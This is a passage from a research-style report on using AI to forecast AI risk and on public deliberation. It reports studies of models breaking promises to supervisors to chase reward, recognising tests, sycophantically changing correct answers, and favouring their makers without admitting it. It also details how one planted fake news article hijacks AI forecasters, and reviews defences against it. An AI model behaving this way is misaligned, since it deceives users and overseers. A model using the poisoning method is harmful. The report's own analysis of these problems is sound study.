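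People also ignore good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as medical diagnosis and misinformation. When AI advice contradicted their first judgement, people accepted it only 34% of the time if it was correct and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong.

One safeguard is to record people's estimates before they see the machine's. Berger and colleagues tested this with their voting rule, which brings in a second person when the first disagrees with the machine. In all ten datasets, the rule was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It did 10 points better than advice when the machine was right, but 12 points worse when the machine was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake as the machine. If those figures held elsewhere, the rule would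 be worth using only where the machine is right more than about 53% of the time. Nobody knows whether machines are that accurate on questions about AI catastrophe.

Machines can also argue for their answers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Each tried, in a text conversation, to change how much people agreed with British policy proposals. On a 0–100 scale of agreement, the AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points and the debaters by about 8.

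The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. Most of the effect faded within five to ten months, but it would still be at full strength for a panel that records its estimates the same week.

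The researchers told the AI to persuade people and measured their opinions on policy rather than their probability estimates, so ordinary forecasting assistants may have less influence. Still, a forecast with hundreds of citations may convince people more than it should. A group could limit the length of the machine's explanation and check a random sample of its claims, but the study did not test these measures on forecasters.

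It is hard to tell whether forecasters already defer to machines. Spiro found that people's errors on different subjects resembled the models' errors even before ChatGPT launched (a correlation of 0.87, but across only five subjects). The models may have learned these biases from people, so similar mistakes are not good evidence of deference.

### When a model gives the answer people want

Training on human ratings can teach a language model to agree with its user even when the user is wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests on medical and mathematical questions in which models changed a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. A worried analyst and a sceptic could therefore ask the same model the same question, reveal their views, and each feel that the answer proved them right.

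Models may sometimes agree with users because they treat the user's opinion as evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models move towards a claim in their instructions even when it isn't presented as the user's belief. If a source described as reliable contradicts the user, they more often agree with the source. *BASIL* (2025) separates this use of evidence from flattery by asking for a probability with no opinion in the question, then with a third party's opinion, and then with the user's. The difference between the last two answers measures flattery. A forecasting group could run this check with little effort, and could avoid much of the problem by leaving its own views out of the question.

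A related problem is reward-seeking, in which a model does what it believes its grader rewards, even against its developers' wishes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained versions of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents. Some documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and others that it rewarded honesty. Each version was given a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version from late in o3's training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that honesty was rewarded. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. None of these versions had received safety training, so released models may behave better.

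Reward-seeking should do little harm when the grader scores forecasts against known outcomes, because accuracy then earns the reward. But any reward given now for a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 has to depend on how good the answer looks. So although test questions with known answers can expose a bad forecaster, doing well on them is weak evidence that a model is reliable on the distant risks that matter most. Højmark and colleagues also give hand-picked examples of models recognising a test and choosing their answers accordingly.

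### When the model or its maker has a stake

Forecasts of AI risk affect the companies that make the forecasting models. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic, their maker. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Claude's reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. The study's biases were often small, and the researchers had developed most of their tests on Claude, which may make Claude look worse than its rivals.

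A second study, *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), found bias in more companies' models. The researchers asked 21 models to discuss 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable to their own makers than other models were. The study found no evidence of this bias in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. OpenAI's models were biased in this study but neutral on the question about the AI bubble, so a model that shows no bias on one test may still show it on another.

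When the Forecasting Research Institute's AI risk dashboard launched, all four of its models came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Their forecasts are not necessarily too low. In Kauk's survey, models gave a higher median risk than AI researchers had, and 88% of their answers named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. Adding models from other makers would reduce the influence of bias toward any one company, but it would not remove bias from an interest that all AI companies share, or errors common to all the models.

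A model's moral preferences can also distort its estimates. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that an answer on one side of a threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered on the favoured side about 90% of the time and GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without bias. A model might also raise a risk estimate because a warning seems likely to do good. To check for this, a group can change the company or purpose mentioned in a question, ask it again, and see whether the answer changes.

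The problem is hardest when the model itself may be the danger. If people cannot trust a model to behave safely, they cannot rely on its assurance that it will. Its estimate of the risk may still be useful, but the group also needs evidence that does not depend on the model's honesty, such as records of past incidents.

### When outsiders plant false evidence

Most AI forecasters search the news, and almost anyone can publish something that looks like news. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) added one invented article per question to an archive of real news. They rebuilt two leading systems, AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system, from published descriptions, and compared them with a simple forecaster that searched once. The table shows how often forecasts that had contradicted the invented article switched to agreeing with it when each system did its own searching.

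| System | Sport | Economic releases | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 16% | 30% | 31% |
| AIA Forecaster | 22% | 46% | 63% |
| Grok system | 26% | 57% | 74% |

The more elaborate systems did worse because they searched more thoroughly and so found the false article more often, in 83–98% of runs compared with 23–33% for the single search. Using models from different makers would not have helped much, since models from all five makers tested usually followed the article after reading it.

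The models could not reliably identify the fake passages. When asked about one passage at a time, they flagged 98% of the fake ones, but also 46% of the genuine ones. At those rates, if one passage in five is fake, only about a third of the flagged passages will be fake. Average accuracy doesn't reveal the attack either, because forecasts improve when the attacker happens to be right and get worse when the attacker is wrong, so the overall score barely changes.

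Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested safeguards on weaker forecasters built from small models. In one case, five false articles raised the forecast that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent from 15% to 95%. One safeguard was to make a separate forecast from each article and take the median. Against a single false article, this cut the share of forecasts that changed sides from 56% to 18%, close to the rate from random variation. It also made forecasts more accurate when there was no attack. But it often failed against five false articles, because a median is only reliable when most of the inputs are genuine.

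Zhang and Stadie combined a similar method with a filter for suspicious articles. The combination resisted small attacks but not larger ones. It also discarded 39% of the genuine news and changed 29% of decisions when there was no attack.

Traceable sources help only if someone verifies them. In Lu and Zhang's tests, false articles labeled with the name of a major news agency moved forecasts by the same amount as those labeled with the name of an obscure website. A list of approved publishers blocked articles from unknown sites, but not articles falsely labeled with an approved publisher's name. Lu and Zhang recommend sources that nobody can forge, such as signed news feeds, but did not test them. Zhang and colleagues propose that every forecast in their planetary system record its evidence and any earlier forecasts it used. This could reveal that ten forecasts depend on one report, but the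 proposal is also untested.

In 29% of attacked runs, the model supervising AIA Forecaster flagged that the story came from a single report or was missing from other coverage, but its confidence was rarely high enough to change the forecast. The system could send such cases to a person, who could contact the supposed source.

Outsiders can also distort market prices, which many AI forecasters follow closely. In simulations in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), a wealthy, biased trader could keep a price wrong if other traders partly followed it. The model in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) predicts that later trades will partly correct such distortions. It also predicts that markets with fewer traders are easier to manipulate, and a market on a specialised AI risk might have few traders. Traders may even manipulate the outcome that settles a bet. According to *Settlement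 Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), Polymarket announced a change to its settlement method in July 2026, after the press reported on a study suggesting that its cryptocurrency bets had been manipulated.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts without anyone cheating. A warning is self-defeating if it leads people to prevent the harm, and self-fulfilling if it helps to cause the harm, as when a forecast of a bank run frightens customers into withdrawing their money.

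Suppose a major blackout caused by AI has a 15% chance of happening without a warning, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts precautions that lower the chance by half a point. A forecast of 10% is then correct, because it lowers the chance to 10%. Now suppose a bank run has a 12% chance of happening without a forecast, and each point in a published forecast adds 0.4 points. The correct forecast is then 20%. In both cases, some incorrect forecasts get a better (lower) expected Brier score than the correct one.

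| Event | Published forecast | Resulting chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout | 10% (honest) | 10% | 0.09 |
| Blackout | 20% (exaggerated) | 5% | 0.07 |
| Bank run | 20% (honest) | 20% | 0.16 |
| Bank run | 0% (understated) | 12% | 0.12 |

The expected score is still (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) for a forecast of *p* and a chance of *q*, but here the forecaster can also change *q*. Pushing *q* towards zero makes the event more predictable, which improves the score by more than the false forecast worsens it.

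In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that every scoring rule that normally rewards only honesty can fail this way, not just the Brier score. In their simulations with the Brier score, errors of more than 5–10 percentage points were common. Special rules can keep forecasts of yes-or-no events close to honest if the forecast's influence is limited, but they make accuracy matter vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can guarantee forecasts arbitrarily close to honest.

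Forecasts can change the outcomes they predict, and conditional forecasts avoid part of this problem. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of officials who impose social distancing whenever a forecast gives more than a 50% chance of many Covid-19 cases. If distancing always works and cases always surge without it, no single forecast can be right, because a high forecast prevents the surge and a low one allows it. But a forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it. Ordinary scoring may still reward dishonest forecasts, because the forecasts influence which policy officials choose, and only the forecast for that policy can be scored.

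These remedies are mathematical results, and the papers that present them include no tests on real forecasts of AI risk. The danger also depends on how much influence a forecaster has. It is probably small if the forecaster is one of several hundred contributors, and greater if the forecaster produces a single official estimate that governments act on.

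## How can the public help decide which risks are acceptable?

Two people can agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe and still disagree about whether to accept the risk. Forecasters and technical experts can estimate the probability, but their skill gives them no special authority over how much danger other people should bear. The public can help decide how much risk is acceptable, and AI systems can help large numbers of people compare their views. So far, public consultations of this kind have mostly produced advice that companies and governments were free to ignore.

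### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Suppose someone values the benefits of advanced AI at 1 and a catastrophe at −*L*. If the chance of catastrophe is *p* and the benefits arrive only if it is avoided, the expected value of going ahead is (1 − *p*) − *pL*. This is positive when *p* is below 1/(1 + *L*). A person who thinks the catastrophe would be 19 times as bad as the benefits are good should accept a risk of up to 5%. A person who thinks it would be 99 times as bad should accept no more than 1%. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 2% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. If both people accepted that estimate, the first would go ahead and the second would not.

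People can also disagree about whether the calculation should include harms such as lost jobs, lost privacy or damage to future generations. Some would reject the calculation altogether, because the people who bear the risk never agreed to it and may gain little from AI. A patient may accept a 1% risk of death from surgery but would object if a company imposed the same risk on a whole town.

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) argues that people affected by AI should have a say in how it is governed. It proposes that experts identify early warning signs to give the public something specific to debate. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes a similar division of work. It argues that a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people who study an issue and make recommendations, is well suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable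 and reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately, but not to diagnosing a technical failure, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information. Officials would have to act quickly in an emergency, but an assembly could set limits on their powers beforehand.

AI companies currently set many of their own risk limits. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that outside evaluators cannot reassure a company's rivals if they judge the company against its own risk thresholds. They want a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and national governments, to consider how fast AI should be developed.

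Applying a publicly chosen threshold would still require good estimates of the risk. If an assembly set the limit at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe, the sceptics who estimated 0.12% would say AI was within the limit, while the worried experts who estimated 20% would say it was far above it.

### How the Habermas Machine finds common ground

Citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members and are expensive to run. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to test whether AI could do some of an assembly's work. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most of them in groups of about five.

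Each person first spends five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on that person's written opinion. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, giving everyone equal weight and preventing near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

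People then rank the leading drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner. Each person privately writes a criticism of the winning draft. The machine uses the criticisms, the original opinions and the winning draft to write revised versions, and the group ranks those too. Finally, people choose between the original winner and the top-ranked revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question, and group members never talk to one another directly.

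To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were about 20% longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers accounted for length. The machine's advantage was modest, the mediators were amateurs, and the comparison covered only first drafts because the mediators could not revise. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but found no significant difference between the machine's and the mediators' statements in summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

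The criticisms were useful. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement 64–68% of the time. In a separate test, they also preferred it to new statements that the machine wrote without seeing the criticisms, so the extra effort alone did not explain the preference.

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side of an issue from the percentage on the other. This gap grew by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves it by 40 points, so the average effect equals one person in every five groups joining the majority. The gap did not grow in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. But views also converged when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

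The researchers repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for three one-hour sessions in 2023. After deliberating, 75% supported reducing the prison population, up from 60%, while views on Brexit did not change. None of the nine questions concerned AI risk.

No independent team appears to have repeated the main experiment. Later research has instead examined parts of the approach, such as whether people want to take part and whether AI summaries are fair.

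### Mapping opinions with Polis

The online platform Polis maps people's disagreements instead of producing a single agreed statement. Participants write short statements and vote on those written by others. Software then groups people who voted alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which have support across them.

The second type, often called bridging statements, can differ from the most popular ones. Suppose 70 participants belong to one group and 30 to another. If 95% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller agree with statement A, its overall support is 72.5%. If 70% of each group agree with statement B, its overall support is 70%, so a simple vote favours A. One way to find bridging statements is to multiply the groups' rates of agreement, which ranks B higher, at 0.49 compared with 0.19 for A.

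This suits questions about acceptable risk, because a government may need to know whether both AI enthusiasts and sceptics support a safety rule. But votes on short statements reveal little about people's reasons. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that language models could help overcome this limitation, since they can read full arguments.

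### The public's priorities for AI safety

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a US non-profit, asked 1,000 Americans about AI risk (*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, 2023). It recruited a sample that matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, and told participants that the results would inform decisions at leading AI companies.

Participants saw pairs of statements about what AI safety should ensure and chose the one they preferred. They could also add their own statements. The final list had 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants, and the software ranked them by how often they won. Participants wrote all of the top five, which suggests that the organisers' list alone would have missed much of what people cared about.

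The top statement was that people should understand AI fully and not rely on something they do not understand. The bottom one was that regulations should be removed. When the organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories, oversight, understanding and governance came first, ahead of every specific risk. Misuse was the highest-ranked risk, and dangers from advanced AI, such as systems taking over, came sixth overall.

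The ranking shows which concerns people put first, but not how much risk they would accept. The organisers also removed statements they could not act on, including one that humanity "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". Removing them was practical for an exercise about improving safety tests, but it excluded the view that no level of risk is acceptable.

OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider the results and respond. Six participants discussed them with the company, and the Collective Intelligence Project made six recommendations, including tests for over-reliance on AI and monitoring of models after release. OpenAI agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough evaluation and described related work it was already doing. It said it generally supported the recommendations but did not say how or when it would carry out any of them.

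### Exercises in 2025 and 2026

More recent exercises have given people more time and information. In November 2025, Stanford brought together 503 people from the United States and India on an AI-assisted discussion platform. They received briefing materials that outside organisations had checked for balance, put questions to experts and talked in small groups.

The same month, the EPFL AI Center and the University of Geneva held an assembly of 40 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers also surveyed 734 residents, and the assembly made 20 proposals, centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. These are conditions on how organisations may use AI, and a company could meet many of them without reducing the chance of a catastrophe.

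The Collective Intelligence Project runs regular international surveys called Global Dialogues. One asked about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that nearly half of respondents wanted stricter rules for agents than for ordinary apps. Most held the agents' builders primarily responsible, ahead of users and regulators.

In a smaller inquiry specifically on AI risk, members of the peace group Project Save the World studied and discussed the subject for five weeks from October 2025. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026) lists the recommendations they agreed on, the first of which concerned the energy and water that data centres use. This shows how much people can differ over which harms count as "AI risk". But the participants were volunteers from one campaigning group,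 so their priorities may not be typical.

### Who takes part

AI-assisted deliberation may put off the people whose doubts about AI matter most. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help to run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If, for example, half the public is sceptical and sceptics are half as likely to join as everyone else, they would make up only a third of the participants. Selecting participants to match the population by age and income would not correct this, so organisers should also match them by attitudes to AI.

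Very large consultations can also be unrepresentative. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes using chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people within months, followed by slower online discussions and citizens' assemblies. Landemore cites a precedent in which Anthropic used AI to interview nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries, but all of them already used its model Claude. Landemore accepts that an unrepresentative consultation would have limited legitimacy, and intends the later discussions and assemblies to correct this.

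The Habermas Machine's designers also recognise that some people will distrust it. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues recommended targeted recruitment, clear explanations and letting participants see and correct the machine's predictions of their preferences. These measures might reassure sceptics, but the designers have not shown that they do.

Time is another barrier, because people still have to read and write even if the mediator is a machine. *Habermolt* (2026) explores having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save effort, but a representative would have to guess how much risk the person it represents would accept after hearing the arguments. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues against handing over that kind of judgement, because people change their minds and come to understand others by taking part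 themselves.

### Whether summaries drop minority views

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten public questions and had 18 language models summarise them. The models systematically under-represented minority views. Another model scored the summaries, and its scores correlated at only about 0.48 with people's ratings, so the size of this bias is uncertain.

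The Habermas Machine did better on its designers' test. Minorities made up 29% of group members on average and had 29% of the weight in the first statements. After the criticisms, their weight rose to 36%. The machine probably did better partly because it chooses statements by predicting everyone's vote, whereas an ordinary model just writes a summary. However, the test measured only how far each statement leaned towards agreeing or disagreeing with the question, so a statement could have the right balance and still leave out the minority's reasons.

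The result may also not hold for larger groups, since the experiments covered only small ones. To reach 1,000 people, Tessler and colleagues suggest forming 100 tables of ten, combining the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and then combining the ten resulting statements. People could check the statements at every level, but small losses of minority influence would accumulate. If a minority kept only 80% of its influence at each of the three stages, a group with 20% of the participants would end up with about 10% of the influence.

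The designers propose checking that predictions are equally accurate for everyone, including people who write in non-standard English, and changing the voting rule if minorities need more protection. They acknowledge that participants might exaggerate their views to influence the result, and call for research into detecting this.

### Whether agreement means better judgement

The Habermas Machine looks for statements that people will endorse, whether or not those people are well informed. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine gives participants no information, and the machine's designers acknowledge that it does not check facts. A group that misunderstands an AI risk could therefore agree on a mistaken statement, just as participants in the Delphi method can converge without becoming more accurate.

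Aiming for agreement can also hide a disagreement that decision-makers need to know about. Almost everyone could endorse the statement "AI companies should take safety seriously", including people who disagree about whether a 1% risk is acceptable. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that pursuing consensus may conflict with Habermas's own idea of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can include a clear account of the points the group disagrees about, and those points could then go to a vote. They also suggest adding expert testimony or an AI system that answers factual questions. Such a system would need close checks, given how persuasive AI can be.

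Enríquez and colleagues cite studies in which deliberation increased people's knowledge and made their views more moderate. But in 2024, Tessler and colleagues described the evidence on citizens' assemblies as mixed, with some studies finding that they led to better decisions and others to worse ones. On questions of value, later outcomes may not show who was right. Organisers can still test whether participants understand the facts, and whether separate groups with the same information reach similar conclusions.

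### Whether anyone has to act on the result

Cremer and Whittlestone distinguish real participation from consultations that help legitimise a technology whose developers have already made up their minds. People may suspect an exercise of being the second kind if an AI company runs or funds it, especially if the company chooses the question and can ignore the answer.

Companies have sometimes used the public's input. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans for principles that an AI model should follow, and trained a model on those principles. Landemore reports that it was less biased in some areas than the standard model. But a small internal team wrote the new principles that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, with advice from outside experts and Claude itself but no public consultation. OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to develop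 ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it never led to anything on the scale OpenAI could support.

The Habermas Machine's designers describe its statements as proposals for people to criticise, revise, and approve or reject, and do not want them to bind anyone. Keeping the statements non-binding limits the harm a faulty one could do, but it leaves the decision with whoever already has the power to make it.

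Landemore hopes that a global statement of principles would gain influence the way the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, as governments and campaigners cited it over several decades. Influence that takes decades to build may come too late for AI systems that change every few months. Countries and companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or computer chips, but governments and chip suppliers would first have to agree to impose those penalties.

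## How can forecasts lead to measures that reduce risk?

A forecast reduces risk only if it changes what someone does. The most useful forecasts for this purpose estimate how much a measure would lower the risk, which is harder than estimating the risk itself. Even a good forecast won't reduce risk if nobody has the time or resources to carry out the measure.

### When a measure is worth its cost

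A measure is worth its cost if it reduces the expected harm by more than that cost. If a measure costs *C* and lowers the probability of a harm of size *H* from *p* to *q*, the condition is (*p* − *q*)*H* > *C*.

Suppose an AI-enabled cyberattack would cause $200 billion in damage, and a security programme would lower its yearly chance from 1% to 0.6%. The expected saving is 0.004 × $200 billion, or $800 million a year, so the programme would be worth funding at a cost of $300 million. Its value depends on how much it reduces the risk, so even a disaster with a 5% chance would not justify spending on a programme that could not affect it.

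Estimates of AI risk often differ by a factor of ten or more. The table shows what happens if both probabilities are ten times lower or higher.

| Yearly chance without and with the programme | Expected saving | Worth $300 million? | Worth $1.5 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.06% | $80 million | No | No |
| 1% and 0.6% | $800 million | Yes | No |
| 10% and 6% | $8 billion | Yes | Yes |

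Someone who considers the three rows equally likely should expect an average saving of about $3 billion, which would justify spending even $1.5 billion on the programme, although the middle estimate alone would not. The highest estimate accounts for 90% of that average. If it had only a 5% chance of being right, and the other two were equally likely, the average saving would be about $820 million, too little to justify a $1.5 billion programme. The decision therefore depends mainly on how likely people think the highest estimate is to be right.

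The same figures show the value of better forecasting. If the rows are equally likely and the programme costs $300 million, knowing which row is right would change the decision only in the lowest case, where it would avoid a net loss of $220 million, so this knowledge is worth about $73 million on average. If the programme costs $1.5 billion, the knowledge would avoid a loss in two of the three cases and is worth about $707 million on average.

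### Why conditional forecasts can mislead

Subtracting one conditional forecast from another may be a poor way to apply the rule. The difference between the chance of a disaster with a new law and the chance without it may reflect the circumstances that lead to the law rather than the law's effects.

In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch asked Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause an event with more than $1 billion in damage. Opus estimated 62% if the United States passed a pause on training the most advanced models before the end of 2026, and 8% if it did not. Opus gave the pause only a 1.5% chance of passing. It argued that Congress would act so quickly only after a severe shock, which would probably also bring heavy damage, so it did not attribute the higher risk to the pause itself.

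The invented figures below show how a helpful pause could produce the same answers. Here the pause lowers the chance of a disaster by a fifth, with or without a shock.

| Situation | How likely it is | Chance that a pause passes | Chance of disaster without a pause | Chance of disaster with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 2% | 60% | 95% | 76% |
| No shock | 98% | 0.3% | 7% | 5.6% |

About 80% of cases with a pause also have a shock, compared with under 1% of cases without a pause. The chance of a disaster is therefore 62% in cases with a pause and 8% in cases without. To find the effect of the pause itself, the forecaster has to keep the chance of a shock at 2% in both calculations. The chance of a disaster is then 7.0% with a pause and 8.8% without.

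Prediction markets have this problem too. Dynomight warned in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that in markets on conditional questions, as in observational studies, two things may go together because a third causes both. Choosing the policy at random would solve this, but no legislature will decide on a pause that way. Alexander describes another approach, in which an AI forecaster estimates the outcome for many combinations of circumstances and then changes only the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for a machine. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works, and the approach would miss any cause that the forecaster left out.

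FutureSearch tells its AI forecaster to imagine advising someone about to make a decision, and to forecast the outcome of each option, including how others would react. The company considers these forecasts reliable only when a specific person provides the relevant context, will decide soon and cannot easily reverse the decision. A foundation awarding a grant fits these conditions, but a legislature debating a law for months does not. FutureSearch bases its confidence on how sensible the forecaster's reasoning looks, which is weaker evidence than a record of accurate causal forecasts.

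At a two-day workshop in 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, brought together about 20 forecasters and specialists who tried to connect forecasts directly with policies. They considered four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how suddenly AI advanced and how far companies and countries cooperated. The specialists identified developments that would make each scenario more likely and matched about 20 of the most important with possible government policies or agreements between AI companies. Mixed teams of forecasters and specialists then estimated probabilities.

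One question was whether more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. The median forecast was either 51% or 68%, depending on policies for computer hardware. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warned against treating the results as authoritative. The number of leading developers is only indirectly related to the chance of catastrophe, so these forecasts were not enough to judge whether the policies' benefits would outweigh their drawbacks.

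One workshop group also wrote a scenario with the same structure as Opus's reasoning. In it, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in five countries, and the resulting publicity leads to an international pause. A forecast of the harm from AI in worlds with a pause would have to include that attack.

### How well AI systems predict the effects of actions

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. They seemed not to fully understand what the conditional questions meant. In November 2026, specialists told Alexander that they thought AI was still worse at such questions than the best superforecasters, but that they expected gradual improvement.

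The institute now tests this with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations compete for territory and technology. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and replay it, which they cannot do with history. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a pilot published in June, changed one civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 pieces of gold. On average, the nine models' new forecasts for the altered games were more accurate than their original forecasts would have been.

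A separate run with Claude Opus 4.5 was less encouraging. The model's Brier score rose from 0.169 to 0.360 when the question involved the change to a republic. That is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. With an "if" clause that changed nothing in the game, the score was 0.165, so the conditional wording alone did not cause the problem.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test in November. The researchers replayed each of eight saved games 1,000 times, so they could compare forecasts by 24 models with how often each event happened instead of with a single outcome. After each model answered a question, they revealed one true fact about later play and asked again. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86–94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so badly that, on average,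 their new forecasts were no more accurate than their old ones.

A simple forecast based on other games beat every model, even though it ignored the new fact. But the models also lost to this kind of forecast on ordinary questions about events that were neither very likely nor very unlikely, so much of their difficulty may have come from the game itself. The researchers generally used the lowest reasoning settings, and more careful reasoning might have helped.

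The models did much better in a simulated epidemic. They forecast how many of 5,000 people would become infected if a quarter, half or nine-tenths of the population received a vaccine. All 23 models in the comparison did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine, with errors about a quarter as large on average. But their training data probably included much more about vaccines than about possible measures against AI catastrophe.

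*RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) found a similar weakness in simulated bank call centres. Ten models usually predicted the direction of a change's effects correctly, but they all overstated the size of several effects. They overestimated about fivefold how many repeat calls an AI voice agent would cause. An error that large could easily reverse a decision. If the security programme in the earlier example really saved $160 million, a fivefold overestimate would put the savings at $800 million and make its $300 million cost seem justified.

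The best real-world evidence is more favourable. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans for economics studies whose results appeared after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 results from 21 papers. Its average squared error, measured in standard deviations, was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models' ranges also contained the true result about as often as they should have.

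Nearly all these studies assigned people to treatments at random, so their results show what the treatments caused. AI forecasters may therefore already be useful for choosing between measures that resemble past trials, such as different ways of training staff, but nobody can run a comparable trial of an international pause.

### Forecasts with and without biological safeguards

The clearest example of using conditional forecasts to compare measures is a 2025 study on biological weapons, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In the study, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then repeated the estimate under different assumptions about AI and safeguards.

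| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most advanced models private, so that nobody could download and alter them, and would prevent users from bypassing restrictions. Governments would also require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

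Lowering the risk from 1.25% to 0.4% would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year, since each epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people. If a government is willing to spend $10 million to prevent one death, the safeguards are worth at least $8.5 billion a year. If the experts' probabilities are ten times too high, the figure falls to $850 million, which could still exceed the cost of screening orders. But the 0.4% assumes both parts are in place, so we can't tell from it how much screening alone would reduce the risk.

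The estimates for AI's abilities also do not measure only a causal effect. A model that matches top virologists on a test probably has other dangerous abilities, and the experts may have considered these when they estimated 1.5%. Making a model worse at the test might then remove only part of the risk.

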